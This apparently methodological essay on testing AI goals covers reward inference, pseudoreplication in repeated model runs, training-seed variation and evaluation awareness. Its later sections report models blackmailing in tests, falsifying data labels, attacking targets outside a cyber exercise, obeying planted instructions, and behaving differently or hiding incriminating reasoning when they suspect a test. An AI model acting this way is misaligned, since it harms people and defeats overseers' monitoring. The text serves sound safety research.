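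The multiplication is valid only if the runs are independent, and the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the probabilities. If a robot with the habit often bounced off shelves and had a 30% chance of ending up in the west, each arrival would multiply the odds by only 3. The calculation also covers only the explanations the experimenter has thought of. If the orange lamp moves west with the dock, a robot that seeks the lamp has the same 90% chance of arriving there, so the runs give no evidence about which of the two the robot seeks.

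### Choosing environments that reveal a reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means using an agent's behaviour to infer what reward it is trying to maximise. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell observed in 2000 that infinitely many rewards can fit an agent's behaviour in a single environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that most research since then had inferred rewards from one fixed environment in order to mimic good behaviour there. Identifying the reward matters more when predicting what the agent will do in a new task.

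Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the experimenter choose the environments. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x, and the path passes through a square y. The agent may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from y. Moving the walls can show that the agent values y, and that it prefers y to x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is no more than four steps away.

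Amin and Singh prove that a small number of experiments is enough to infer the agent's goal if the experimenter can change the rules of movement at will. First, the experimenter pairs up the places in the environment and lets the agent choose one from each pair. The winners go on to another round, as in a knockout tournament, until only the best place is left. A similar tournament finds the worst. The agent then chooses between staying where it is and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst place.

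Suppose the robot's tournaments show that the dock is the best place and a blocked corridor is the worst. We can score the dock as 1 and the corridor as 0. The robot is at the packing table, where it can stay or make a move that has a 50% chance of taking it to the dock and a 50% chance of taking it to the corridor. If it stays, the table is worth at least 0.5. If it then accepts a gamble with a 75% chance of reaching the dock, the table is worth at most 0.75. Each choice halves the range, so ten choices fix the value to within about a thousandth.

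The experimenter can do this for every place at once by observing what the agent would do in each one. With an AI model, the experimenter can start a separate copy in each place. A warehouse with 1,000 places would need about 30 experiments: ten to find the best place, ten to find the worst and ten rounds of gambles.

Experiments cannot remove all ambiguity about an agent's rewards. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change what the agent will do. Amin and Singh regard this as a difference of units, like counting money in cents instead of dollars. They also point out that no experiment can rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything, since an indifferent agent might do anything, including act exactly as if it had a goal.

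The proof assumes that the agent always acts optimally for a fixed reward, which requires it to understand each new environment perfectly. It also assumes that the experimenter can let a robot go from the packing table to the dock in a single move. Amin and Singh therefore also simulated a more realistic case, a ten-by-ten maze in which the experimenter could only add and remove walls. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best method misjudged at least one square's value by more than 5 points. The largest error fell to about 0.97 after 25 random mazes, and to about 0.27 after 25 mazes chosen to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible.

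### An agent that may be irrational

Neither people nor AI models always act optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider what an observer can infer about an agent's preferences without knowing how rational the agent is. They divide the agent into a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into a policy and includes the agent's biases. The observer sees only the policy, and many combinations of planner and reward produce the same policy.

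For example, the robot may have the goal of reaching the dock and plan well, or it may have the goal of avoiding the dock and always choose the action that serves that goal worst. Either way, it goes west when the dock moves west, so seeing it arrive doesn't change the odds between the two explanations. This problem is worse than the one Amin and Singh solved, because no choice of environment can separate the explanations.

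Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward. By this measure, the two explanations are almost equally complex, since turning one into the other only means reversing two signs. We therefore can't reject the second for being more complicated. Some of the simplest explanations give no information about what the agent wants. One gives the agent a reward for doing exactly what it does, and another gives it no preferences and a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.

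They argue that a sensible account of a person is probably more complicated than these. It has to separate what the person wants from the mistakes they make, down to details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Simplicity would then favour the wrong explanations. An assistant that relied on the policy alone could not rule out doing great harm, because whatever it did, some reward that fitted the person's behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

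Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that preferences can be inferred. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share some assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A few such assumptions about the planner and the reward might be enough to infer the rest from data. It would be reasonable to assume, for instance, that the robot does not consistently work out what would best serve its goal and then do the opposite.

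How much the problem matters also depends on what the experimenter wants to know. The robot that seeks the dock and the one that tries to avoid it but fails do the same thing in every warehouse, so either description is enough to predict the robot's movements. The choice matters to someone who wants to help the robot get what it wants, or to improve its planner while keeping its reward. The theorem also applies to an observer who already knows the whole policy and has nothing left to predict, but a real experimenter has seen only part of it. Unlike "it wants to do what it did", the hypothesis "it wants to reach the dock" lets the experimenter predict what the robot will do when the dock is in a new place, and then check the prediction.

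### Beliefs about actions nobody has tried

An agent's behaviour also depends on what it believes about the world. Suppose the robot values a charge at 10 points and loses 3 points by making a trip to a new west dock. If it thinks there is only a 20% chance that the new dock works, the trip is worth 10 × 0.2 − 3 = −1, and it stays away. A second robot values a charge at only 4 points but is 80% sure that the dock works. The trip is then worth 4 × 0.8 − 3 = 0.2, so the second robot goes, even though it values charging less than the first.

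*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses this kind of gap between beliefs and behaviour in a proof. The proof constructs a model of the world that fits every observed interaction. In the cases nobody has observed, the model assigns the worst outcome to one action and the best to the other. An agent with this model would favour the second action as strongly as the observations allow. Swapping the two outcomes gives a model that fits equally well, but an agent with that model would favour the first action. So even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what it will do in a situation unlike any seen before.

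Experimenters can address this limit when they can create the new situation. They can install a west dock in the simulation, start fifty copies and see what happens. They can also control the robot's beliefs, for example by letting it charge at the west dock once before the test. If it then makes the trip, its earlier reluctance probably came from doubt about the dock rather than indifference to charging. The limit remains for situations that nobody can safely create or has thought to try. For example, a developer cannot safely give an agent real control over a power station to see what it would do, because the world cannot be reset afterwards.

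### Whether the measures are objective

Rajcic and Søgaard, who argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, raise several problems besides how finely to specify a goal. Most of the formal measures assume a single agent in an environment that does not react strategically. In one of their examples, two mice compete for cheese, and the second sees the first move away from it. The first mouse may be bluffing, or it may be bad at following a scent. The second has to work out which, while the first may be working out what the second will think. The computation needed grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, so it quickly becomes impractical.

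Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help identify its goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

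This experiment is weak evidence against the methods researchers use. Two networks can compute the same thing with very different weights, so a common pattern is hard to find in raw weights. Arghal and colleagues instead applied probes to the activity of a single model, and the probes could locate the goal square on a grid. Sorting points into two classes is also a poor example of pursuing a goal, because the networks never act on anything. But better probes would not answer Rajcic and Søgaard's other argument. A mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese, so what counts as its goal depends partly on what is yellow in its surroundings.

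Rajcic and Søgaard are right that all the scores above depend on the formal model as well as on the system. MEG changes with the features the experimenter chooses, and Orseau and colleagues' probabilities change with the list of devices. But a measurement can depend on a choice of framework without being arbitrary. Once the experimenter states two explanations and the probability of arriving at the dock under each, anyone who accepts those probabilities calculates the same factor of 18. Anyone who disputes the probabilities can test them by building the warehouse.

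The same reply works for part of the problem of specifying a goal. If someone suggests that the robot only wants to be within a metre of the dock, the experimenter can put a barrier around the dock that stops the robot half a metre short. Every such test leaves finer distinctions unsettled, but many of them will not matter to the robot's owners. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where appropriate. They would prefer to study goal-directed behaviour in realistic simulations with many agents, though they acknowledge that people may use AI agents in ways that today's simulations do not include.

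Copying and resetting can also simplify the case of the two mice. An experimenter can replace the second mouse with a program that follows a fixed script, run the first mouse many times from the same starting point, and change one line of the script. This shows how the first mouse responds to what the second one does, without calculating what each thinks about the other. It doesn't show what they would do if both could adapt.

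## How much evidence a thousand runs of one model provide

Suppose an experimenter runs one model of the simulated warehouse robot 1,000 times across 20 warehouse layouts, and it docks in 600 runs. The usual formula puts its docking rate between 57% and 63%. The runs provide strong evidence about what this model does in those layouts, but much less about what it would do in others. They provide hardly any evidence about a second model, even one that the same company trained in the same way.

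### Eight bags of leaves

Counting a thousand runs of one model as 1,000 separate subjects is a mistake ecologists call pseudoreplication. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, imagines someone who wants to know whether maple leaves rot at different rates on a lake bed at depths of 1 metre and 10 metres. This person puts eight mesh bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth and collects them after a month. A statistical test may well find a difference between the two spots, but the data can't show whether two spots at the same depth would have differed as much.

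*Pseudoreplication* means testing for an effect as though repeated measurements of one subject were independent subjects. Hurlbert found it in 27% of 176 field studies, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests. In language model research, it happens when someone collects 1,000 answers from one model and analyses them as if they came from 1,000 participants, an example from Lin's *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025). *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the mistake is hard to spot because it leaves the average unchanged and only narrows the interval around it. For one measurement in that study, counting every answer separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

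Some biologists think the worry about pseudoreplication is overdone. *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, by Schank, argues that it comes from misunderstanding hypothesis testing and statistical independence. Whether the label applies depends on what the experimenter is claiming. Eight bags at one spot are a good way to measure that spot, and 1,000 runs from one saved state are a good way to measure what one model does from that state. Hurlbert's definition allows for this, since it locates the error in the combination of the data, the test and the hypothesis. He later added that some experiments without replicated treatments can support a valid test.

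### Where the variation comes from

An experimenter who repeats a run averages out only one of the five main sources of variation.

| Source | What differs | What the experimenter has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Which tokens the model happens to draw | The same prompt |
| Wording | How the prompt expresses the same facts | The prompt, in several phrasings |
| Scenario | The situation the model is in | The test, in many situations |
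| Training run | Chance events during training | The training |
| Model family | The design, data and methods behind the model | The study, on models from several developers |

Random sampling is often the smallest of these sources of variation. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of how models count things in pictures, ran every model three times under each condition. The standard deviation between repeats ranged from 0.19 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra to 2.47 for Kimi K3. Three repeats give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the researchers pooled the figures and treated any gap below 1.93 points as noise.

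The choice of scenarios can affect a result more than the variation between repeat runs does. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents that bargain on a person's behalf, the model Gemma-4-E4B succeeded in 54%, 54% and 56% of cases in three runs of the full test. The interval that allowed for the choice of scenarios was wider, at 50% to 58%. Repeat runs varied more when fewer cases counted towards a result. In the first run, Qwen3.5-9B in 57% of the relevant cases followed instructions that someone had planted in the material it was reading, compared with 46% and 47% in the next two runs.

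### Counting the independent observations

Runs in the same layout resemble one another, because a layout that hides the dock behind two shelves makes docking rarer in every run. The *within-scenario correlation* measures this resemblance. It is the share of all the variation in the results that comes from differences between scenarios. At 0 the scenario makes no difference, and at 1 every run of a scenario ends the same way. The *effective sample size* is the number of fully independent runs that would give an equally precise average:

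effective sample size = total runs / (1 + (runs per scenario − 1) × within-scenario correlation)

With 20 layouts, 50 runs in each and a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.3), or about 64. The interval for the docking rate widens from 57–63% to 48–72%. A correlation of 0.3 implies large differences between layouts. With an average rate of 60%, the robot's true docking rate varies between layouts with a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points.

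| Layouts | Runs in each | Total runs | Effective sample size | 95% interval around 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 54 | ± 13 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 64 | ± 12 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 65 | ± 12 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 | ± 6 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | ± 3 points |

Doubling the runs from 1,000 to 2,000 adds the equivalent of about one independent observation. Even with unlimited runs, 20 layouts could never provide the equivalent of more than 20 / 0.3, or about 67, independent observations. Spreading the same 1,000 runs over 100 layouts provides four times as much evidence as using 20. The extra layouts have to be really different, though. An old layout with one box moved doesn't count as new, and ten paraphrases of a story about blackmail count as one story.

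Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the method for tests of language models. He treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that the researchers could have asked, and calculates the standard error from groups of related questions instead of single answers. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, this made the standard error for an Anthropic model about three times as large. On another reading test it added only 10%, so researchers have to measure the correlation between related answers in their own data.

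Miller also calculates how much repeating each question reduces the variance of the average score. If the questions range evenly from ones the model never gets right to ones it always gets right, the correlation between answers to the same question is one third. Asking each question twice instead of once then cuts the variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No amount of repetition can cut it by more than two thirds.

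Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero and running each scenario only once, unless the experimenter wants to know how the model behaves at that setting. A robot that docks in 60% of runs in one layout and 40% in another might, at temperature zero, always dock in the first and never in the second. This removes the variation between runs but increases the variation between layouts, and only testing more layouts can reduce the resulting uncertainty. In Miller's example, where the questions are evenly spread in difficulty, the variation between questions triples.

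All these calculations assume that the scenarios are a fair sample of the situations the experimenter cares about. Researchers who rewrite a scenario until a model misbehaves have not drawn a fair sample, and no formula corrects for that.

### Using the same scenarios in both conditions

Most tests for goals compare two conditions, such as a threat and no threat. Running both conditions in the same scenarios makes the comparison more precise, because each scenario's difficulty affects both.

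Suppose the robot docks in 60% of runs when its battery is low and 40% when its battery is full, with 50 runs in each of 20 layouts per condition. If the experimenter used different layouts for the two conditions, the 95% interval for the 20-point difference would run from about 3 to 37 points. Now suppose the layouts are the same and the docking rates rise and fall together across them, with a correlation of 0.9. The experimenter subtracts one rate from the other in each layout and averages the 20 differences. The interval narrows to about 14 to 26 points, from the same number of runs. (With only 20 layouts, both intervals should really be slightly wider.)

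Miller recommends this kind of paired analysis for comparing two models on the same questions. It also suits tests of one model under two conditions, because resets prevent the carry-over effects that complicate such tests on animals.

Pairing doesn't remove variation in the effect from one layout to another. If a full battery keeps the robot away from the dock in half the layouts and makes no difference in the rest, the experimenter still needs many layouts to estimate the average effect. Finding out what distinguishes the two kinds of layout would also be useful.

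### The same question in other words

Psychologists faced the problem of wording long before language models existed. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) recounts a thought experiment that Herbert Clark used in 1973. One experimenter thinks people do a task better with nouns than with verbs, and another thinks the opposite. Each chooses some words, recruits plenty of participants and gets a statistically significant result that supports his view. Both results may be correct for the words used, but neither experimenter has shown anything about nouns and verbs in general, because each tested many people on one small set of words. Someone who runs a single story about shutdown 1,000 times has the same problem.

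Language models can be more sensitive to wording than people are. Lin's review describes a study in which GPT models seemed to have human-like moral preferences, such as saving more lives. When other researchers changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences reversed. Across studies, trivial formatting changes, such as extra spaces or different punctuation, shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Most of these results come from models that are several years old.

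Evidence on newer models is mixed. In the UK AI Security Institute's study of 23 models, changing the date or the tag names hardly affected misbehaviour. But *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), which tested GPT-5.2 among others, found that conclusions about whether a model was biased could change with how the prompt indicated a user's group, for example by a name or by earlier conversation. Rerunning the two smaller models with new random seeds made very little difference. A name and a conversation carry somewhat different information, so this is more than a change of wording. But a researcher might still choose between them without much thought, and thousands more runs with the same names would not have shown that the conclusion depended on that choice.

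### Models trained in the same way

Training also involves chance, since the weights usually start from random values, and the training examples come in random order. A seed determines both, so researchers can change only the seed and see how much the resulting models differ.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used three full pretraining runs for each of 25 collections of text. They gave two copies of each resulting model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models of about a billion parameters each. They then measured how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 prompts designed to get round its refusals.

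Two models from the same pretraining run failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models from different runs on the same text and 0.779 for models trained on different text. So which prompts a model failed on depended much more on chance differences between pretraining runs than on the training text. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run on their own computers with its original seed, the new models resembled the original barely more than models with different seeds did.

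By contrast, the text accounted for about 49% of the variation in how often a model failed overall, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety training for 19%, although all three figures are very uncertain. If goals vary in the same way as refusals, two models from one recipe might pursue a useless key equally often but in different grids.

Seeds also matter in *fine-tuning*, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless questions and answers, five times for each combination of model and data. In the most extreme case, the fine-tuned model complied with 73% or 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. Fine-tuning made the model more harmful in every combination, so one run would have shown the direction of the effect but not its size.

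A larger model varied even more. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek, using three seeds. All three versions reasoned in Greek, but they failed to give their answer on the requested line in 3%, 10% and 41% of cases. Someone who had only the third version might have concluded that this training makes models ignore instructions. The researchers estimate that they would need about 11 training runs per method to confirm their largest effect on accuracy, 6.3 percentage points, and about 40 to confirm an effect half that size.

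Even the direction of an effect can depend on the run. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) covers 602 training runs in which the effect often varied by more than its average, so it mainly reports how often the training reduced misbehaviour rather than by how much.

Some results vary little between training runs. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) trained models with three seeds and tested their grammar under thousands of combinations of rule and training condition. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02. The gaps tended to be larger for rules that the models had learned poorly. Perhaps training runs differ mainly in what the training data leave open. If so, a goal such as going right instead of getting the coin would be especially likely to vary, because the agent earned the same points either way. This is a guess, because none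 of these studies tested goals.

Few researchers check whether their results hold when a model is trained again. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) attributes this to the cost of fine-tuning large models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets but trained each of the 104 combinations only once, and it warns that its uncertainty intervals leave out the variation between training runs. For the largest commercial models, only the developer could repeat the training, and it has little reason to pay for a second run.

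### One model or many

None of this matters to a company that wants to know whether the model it is about to install in its warehouse robots will leave work to recharge. Every robot will run on the same weights, so the claim concerns only that model. The company should test it on layouts and instructions like those the robots will meet, and doesn't need to test other models. A single agent that runs past the coin is also enough to show that training with coins can produce such an agent, but not to show how often it does.

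The closest parallel in animal research to running one model a thousand times is the study of one remarkable animal. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) recounts the case of Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic until it emerged that his owner was unconsciously giving him cues. Testing only Hans was reasonable, because the claim was about Hans. But another thousand sums with the owner in view would have produced more right answers without showing whether Hans was calculating or following cues. Hiding the owner would have been more useful, just as changing a model's scenario is more useful than repeating it.

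Results from a single model can matter more than results from a single animal, because one model may work for millions of people, while biologists usually study an individual rat to learn about rats in general.

Supporting a claim about a kind of training requires many separately trained models. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to find objects, such as a red cross or a black ring, in mazes. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, running each of 276 pairs 100 times. Among the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, shape tended to influence the choice more than colour, and agents trained on two goals in turn kept some preference for features of the first. These patterns support general claims about the training because they held across many agents,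 which a hundred times as many runs of one agent could not have shown.

However, copying can reintroduce pseudoreplication. Brown and Young made 96 of those 108 agents by copying 12 agents that had trained on one goal and training each copy on a second. Any quirk that one of the 12 had picked up by chance could have passed to all eight of its copies. A claim about how first goals persist is therefore based on between 12 and 96 independent subjects.

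*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) notes that models from different companies aren't fully independent either. They learn from much of the same text, and developers borrow one another's methods. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), Lin advises researchers with fewer than about five models to limit their conclusions to those models. He suggests at least 20 for analyses that estimate how much models differ.

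## When the model recognises the test or already knows the expected answer

Twenty separately trained models can all give the same misleading result if each works out that it is in a test. A reset removes what a model learned in earlier runs but leaves the scenario unchanged, so the model can notice anything that looks artificial again in every run. A reset also doesn't remove what the model read during training, which may include descriptions of the same experiment and its usual result.

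### How often models recognise a test

To measure evaluation awareness, researchers can ask the model whether it is in a test, search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or look for signs in its internal activity. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement by asking nine leading models which of 1,000 transcripts, collected from 61 sources, came from tests and which came from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives the best score as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

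Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models, choosing up to five questions that worked well for each model. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

Whether a model calls a conversation a test depends on what it is asked. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motive behind some conversations from two sets of test tasks, it almost never called them tests. When they asked where the same conversations came from, it called them tests about nine times in ten. Asking can also plant the idea. If this makes every transcript seem equally more test-like, the AUROC doesn't change, because the transcripts stay in the same order. But it may raise suspicion most about real conversations that were already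 ambiguous. A high score therefore shows that a model can tell tests from real use when asked, but not that it thinks about the difference unprompted.

Searching the model's reasoning has the opposite weakness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests far more often than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, but it mentioned being tested far less often unprompted. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that awareness had fallen.

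According to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic found signs in Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Other figures come from *system cards*, the reports that developers publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator.

| Model | What the evaluators counted | Rate | Reported by |
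|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Remarks in its reasoning, in tests for scheming | Up to a third of runs | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Remarks in its reasoning, early and late in training | 20%, rising to 80% | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Answers when asked; unprompted remarks | 12.5%; 11.0% | Donnelly and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Answers when asked; unprompted remarks | 45.5%; 2.3% | Donnelly and colleagues |
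| GPT-5.5 | Remarks in its reasoning, in Apollo's tests | 27.7% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, at the same reasoning effort | 41.1% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, at maximum effort | 50.6% | OpenAI |

The rows come from different scenarios, so only the two Opus models and the two GPT models can be compared with each other. Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models, so its true rate may be higher, as Transformer points out.

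Anthropic sounds less alarmed in its recent cards. In May 2026 it reported "concerning hints" that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of being tested, and a tendency to reason about how its answers would be graded, but found only modest effects on its behaviour. A month later, Anthropic called the rates of both in Claude Mythos 5 significant. It had earlier left the full results of an expanded version of the blackmail tests out of its card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Willison quotes, because the model often remarked that the scenarios were tests and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in them to be representative.

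Running more copies does not help when the model recognises the test. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. The large number of runs makes Astra's rate precise, but Apollo concluded that such low rates are weak evidence of how well Astra's goals match what people intend, because Astra often remarked on being tested and Apollo had little time.

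### Suppressing or inducing the recognition

In the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 made threats far more often when it said the situation was real, but this comparison relied on the model's own judgement of which runs were real. To find out how recognising a test affects the model's behaviour, an experimenter has to control that recognition. The experimenter can leave one copy unchanged and suppress the recognition in another or induce it in a third.

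Researchers have tried this by editing the model's reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. They also cite Amelie Knecht and colleagues (2026), who made similar edits to open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. Both results may be right, since the first study measured covert actions by agents and the second measured answers to questions. An inserted sentence can also change a model's next step without changing the final outcome, as happened in the blackmail runs.

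Anthropic instead suppressed the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. This made the model modestly more likely to go along with harmful instructions and misuse but had little effect on other tests, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. This may mean that the ordinary tests had made the model look slightly safer than it would be in real use. Anthropic offers another possible explanation, that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, and that it may do this with real users too. In that case, the suppression weakened a safeguard that would have worked outside the tests.

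thezvi remarks that it should not be difficult to find out. An experimenter could apply the same suppression while the model handles recorded misuse attempts by real users. If it cooperated more with those as well, Anthropic's second interpretation would gain support. Another copy should receive an equally large push in a random direction, to show how much of the change comes from disturbing the network at all.

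To make the effects of such interventions easier to see, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to leave any mention of the test out of its reasoning. They then tried to strengthen and weaken this recognition. The table gives the share of answers with the symbol for two public tests, MMLU (exam questions) and HarmBench (harmful requests).

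| Intervention | Exam questions | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 5.0% |
| Told that this is an evaluation | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| Told that this is not an evaluation | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Told that it is deployed | 98.3% | 3.3% |
| Internal activity pushed towards "evaluation" | 99.9% | 40.8% |
| Internal activity pushed towards "deployment" | 90.6% | 0.2% |

The model evidently responds to what people tell it about its situation, but it is less clear whether it believes them. Its training had linked the symbol to evaluations, so "this is not an evaluation" could work as an instruction to leave the symbol out, even if the model still recognises an exam question. Pushing the model's internal activity involves no such sentence, and the symbol still appeared in 90.6% of answers to exam questions. Either the push was too weak to remove the recognition, or the sentence did more than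 remove it. Donnelly and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for why "deployed" had so little effect: someone can test a deployed model.

Ideally, researchers could look inside the model to check that the recognition had gone. Donnelly and colleagues tested how well three kinds of tool for reading a model's internal activity could predict whether the symbol would appear. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the best versions of the three had median scores of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63 across four sets of prompts. Researchers who suppress evaluation awareness cannot yet rely on these tools to confirm that the suppression worked.

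Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better, either. In the tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran for Astra's system card, the model faced difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs it attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into software that other people use. All of this was simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility in its reasoning. If it attacks only when it has correctly worked out that nobody can be hurt, the runs are much weaker evidence about what it would do to a real target. But the institute notes that other companies' models have wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before doing real damage outside their task, so a model's belief that it is in a test is a poor guarantee that its actions are harmless.

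### Rerunning tasks that people really set

Another approach is to start from real work, so that there is less for the model to recognise. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and forked each run before the last turn. It kept the earlier conversation, restored the files, and replaced the original model with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, each of which produced a new last turn. Another language model supplied the software tools' responses.

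A monitoring program flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks, well below the rates in Apollo's invented scenarios, although the two sets of tests also differ in other ways.

That is still much more than the 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from a mixture of models. Something in the reconstruction may have revealed that it was a simulation. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the original out of each pair, it chose Astra's rerun 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When OpenAI used a broader measure that counts any reasoning about grading, rewards or monitoring, it found almost identical rates in the simulation and in real use.

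OpenAI also compared only the tasks in which neither model had remarked on being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. So stated awareness does not explain the difference between the models, but unstated awareness might. The detection method might also contribute, because OpenAI looked for misbehaviour by judging the models' reasoning. The same system card reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down anything incriminating, so some of its misbehaviour may have gone unflagged.

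The earlier turns are a subtler problem because another model may have written them. Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's conversations, and all six rated Claude Opus 4.5's as the most like real use. They then deleted up to nine messages from the end of each conversation and had the judging model write replacements. Which model wrote the original conversation still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in the judgements. A model that takes over another model's conversation therefore sees clues, some of them false, about whether it is in a test. Using conversations from the same family of models reduces the problem, but a new model has no conversations of its own until people start using it.

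The main difficulty in testing for goals is that informative situations are rare. Real coding tasks, for example, almost never include a plan to replace the agent that afternoon. Experimenters can add such a plan to a real task, which is probably better than inventing a whole company, but the plan is then the only artificial item in the folder. Giving another copy the same folder with an equally unexpected but irrelevant message would show how much the model reacts to the oddity itself.

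### Experiments that the model has read about

Unlike Adams's rats, a language model trained in 2026 may have been trained on the blackmail study, the criticism of it and many newspaper articles about both. It can then recognise the scenario, and it also has a description of what models do in it. It might make the threat because the published accounts describe models doing so, or refrain because it recognises the scenario as a test that good models pass.

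There is some evidence that reading about tests changes how models behave in them. Katharina Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) report that models whose training has taught them how evaluations are designed may score as safer, even when they never mention being tested. Donnelly and colleagues used a similar effect to build their model. They trained it on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional company whose models write § whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. The documents were enough to make the model start doing this itself, but it also debated at length whether it should, and the researchers needed further training to stop the debate. Ninety million tokens on one subject is far more than a few papers among everything else a model reads, so this result shows that the effect is possible but doesn't show how large it usually is.

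A model can know the expected answer without having read about the particular experiment. Summerfield and colleagues point out that training text is full of human schemes to deceive people and gain power, which models could copy and adapt. Schulz and Scheuber call imitation of training text *extrapolation*. They consider it the most important rival explanation for any state that researchers claim to have produced in a language model, and they propose two ways to test for it.

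### Asking other models to predict the result

When the experimenter produces the behaviour by giving the model something to read, Schulz and Scheuber recommend a *forecast*. At least two language models that take no part in the experiment read the same material and predict the measurement twice, once for a person who has read the material and once for a model that has. The experimenter varies the wording of the request and decides beforehand how close a prediction must be to count as correct.

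The forecasting models should come from other developers. A copy of the subject would be no use, since it might predict correctly only because it has the same weights. Where possible, one forecasting model should have finished training before the experiment was published, so that the result can't be in its training data.

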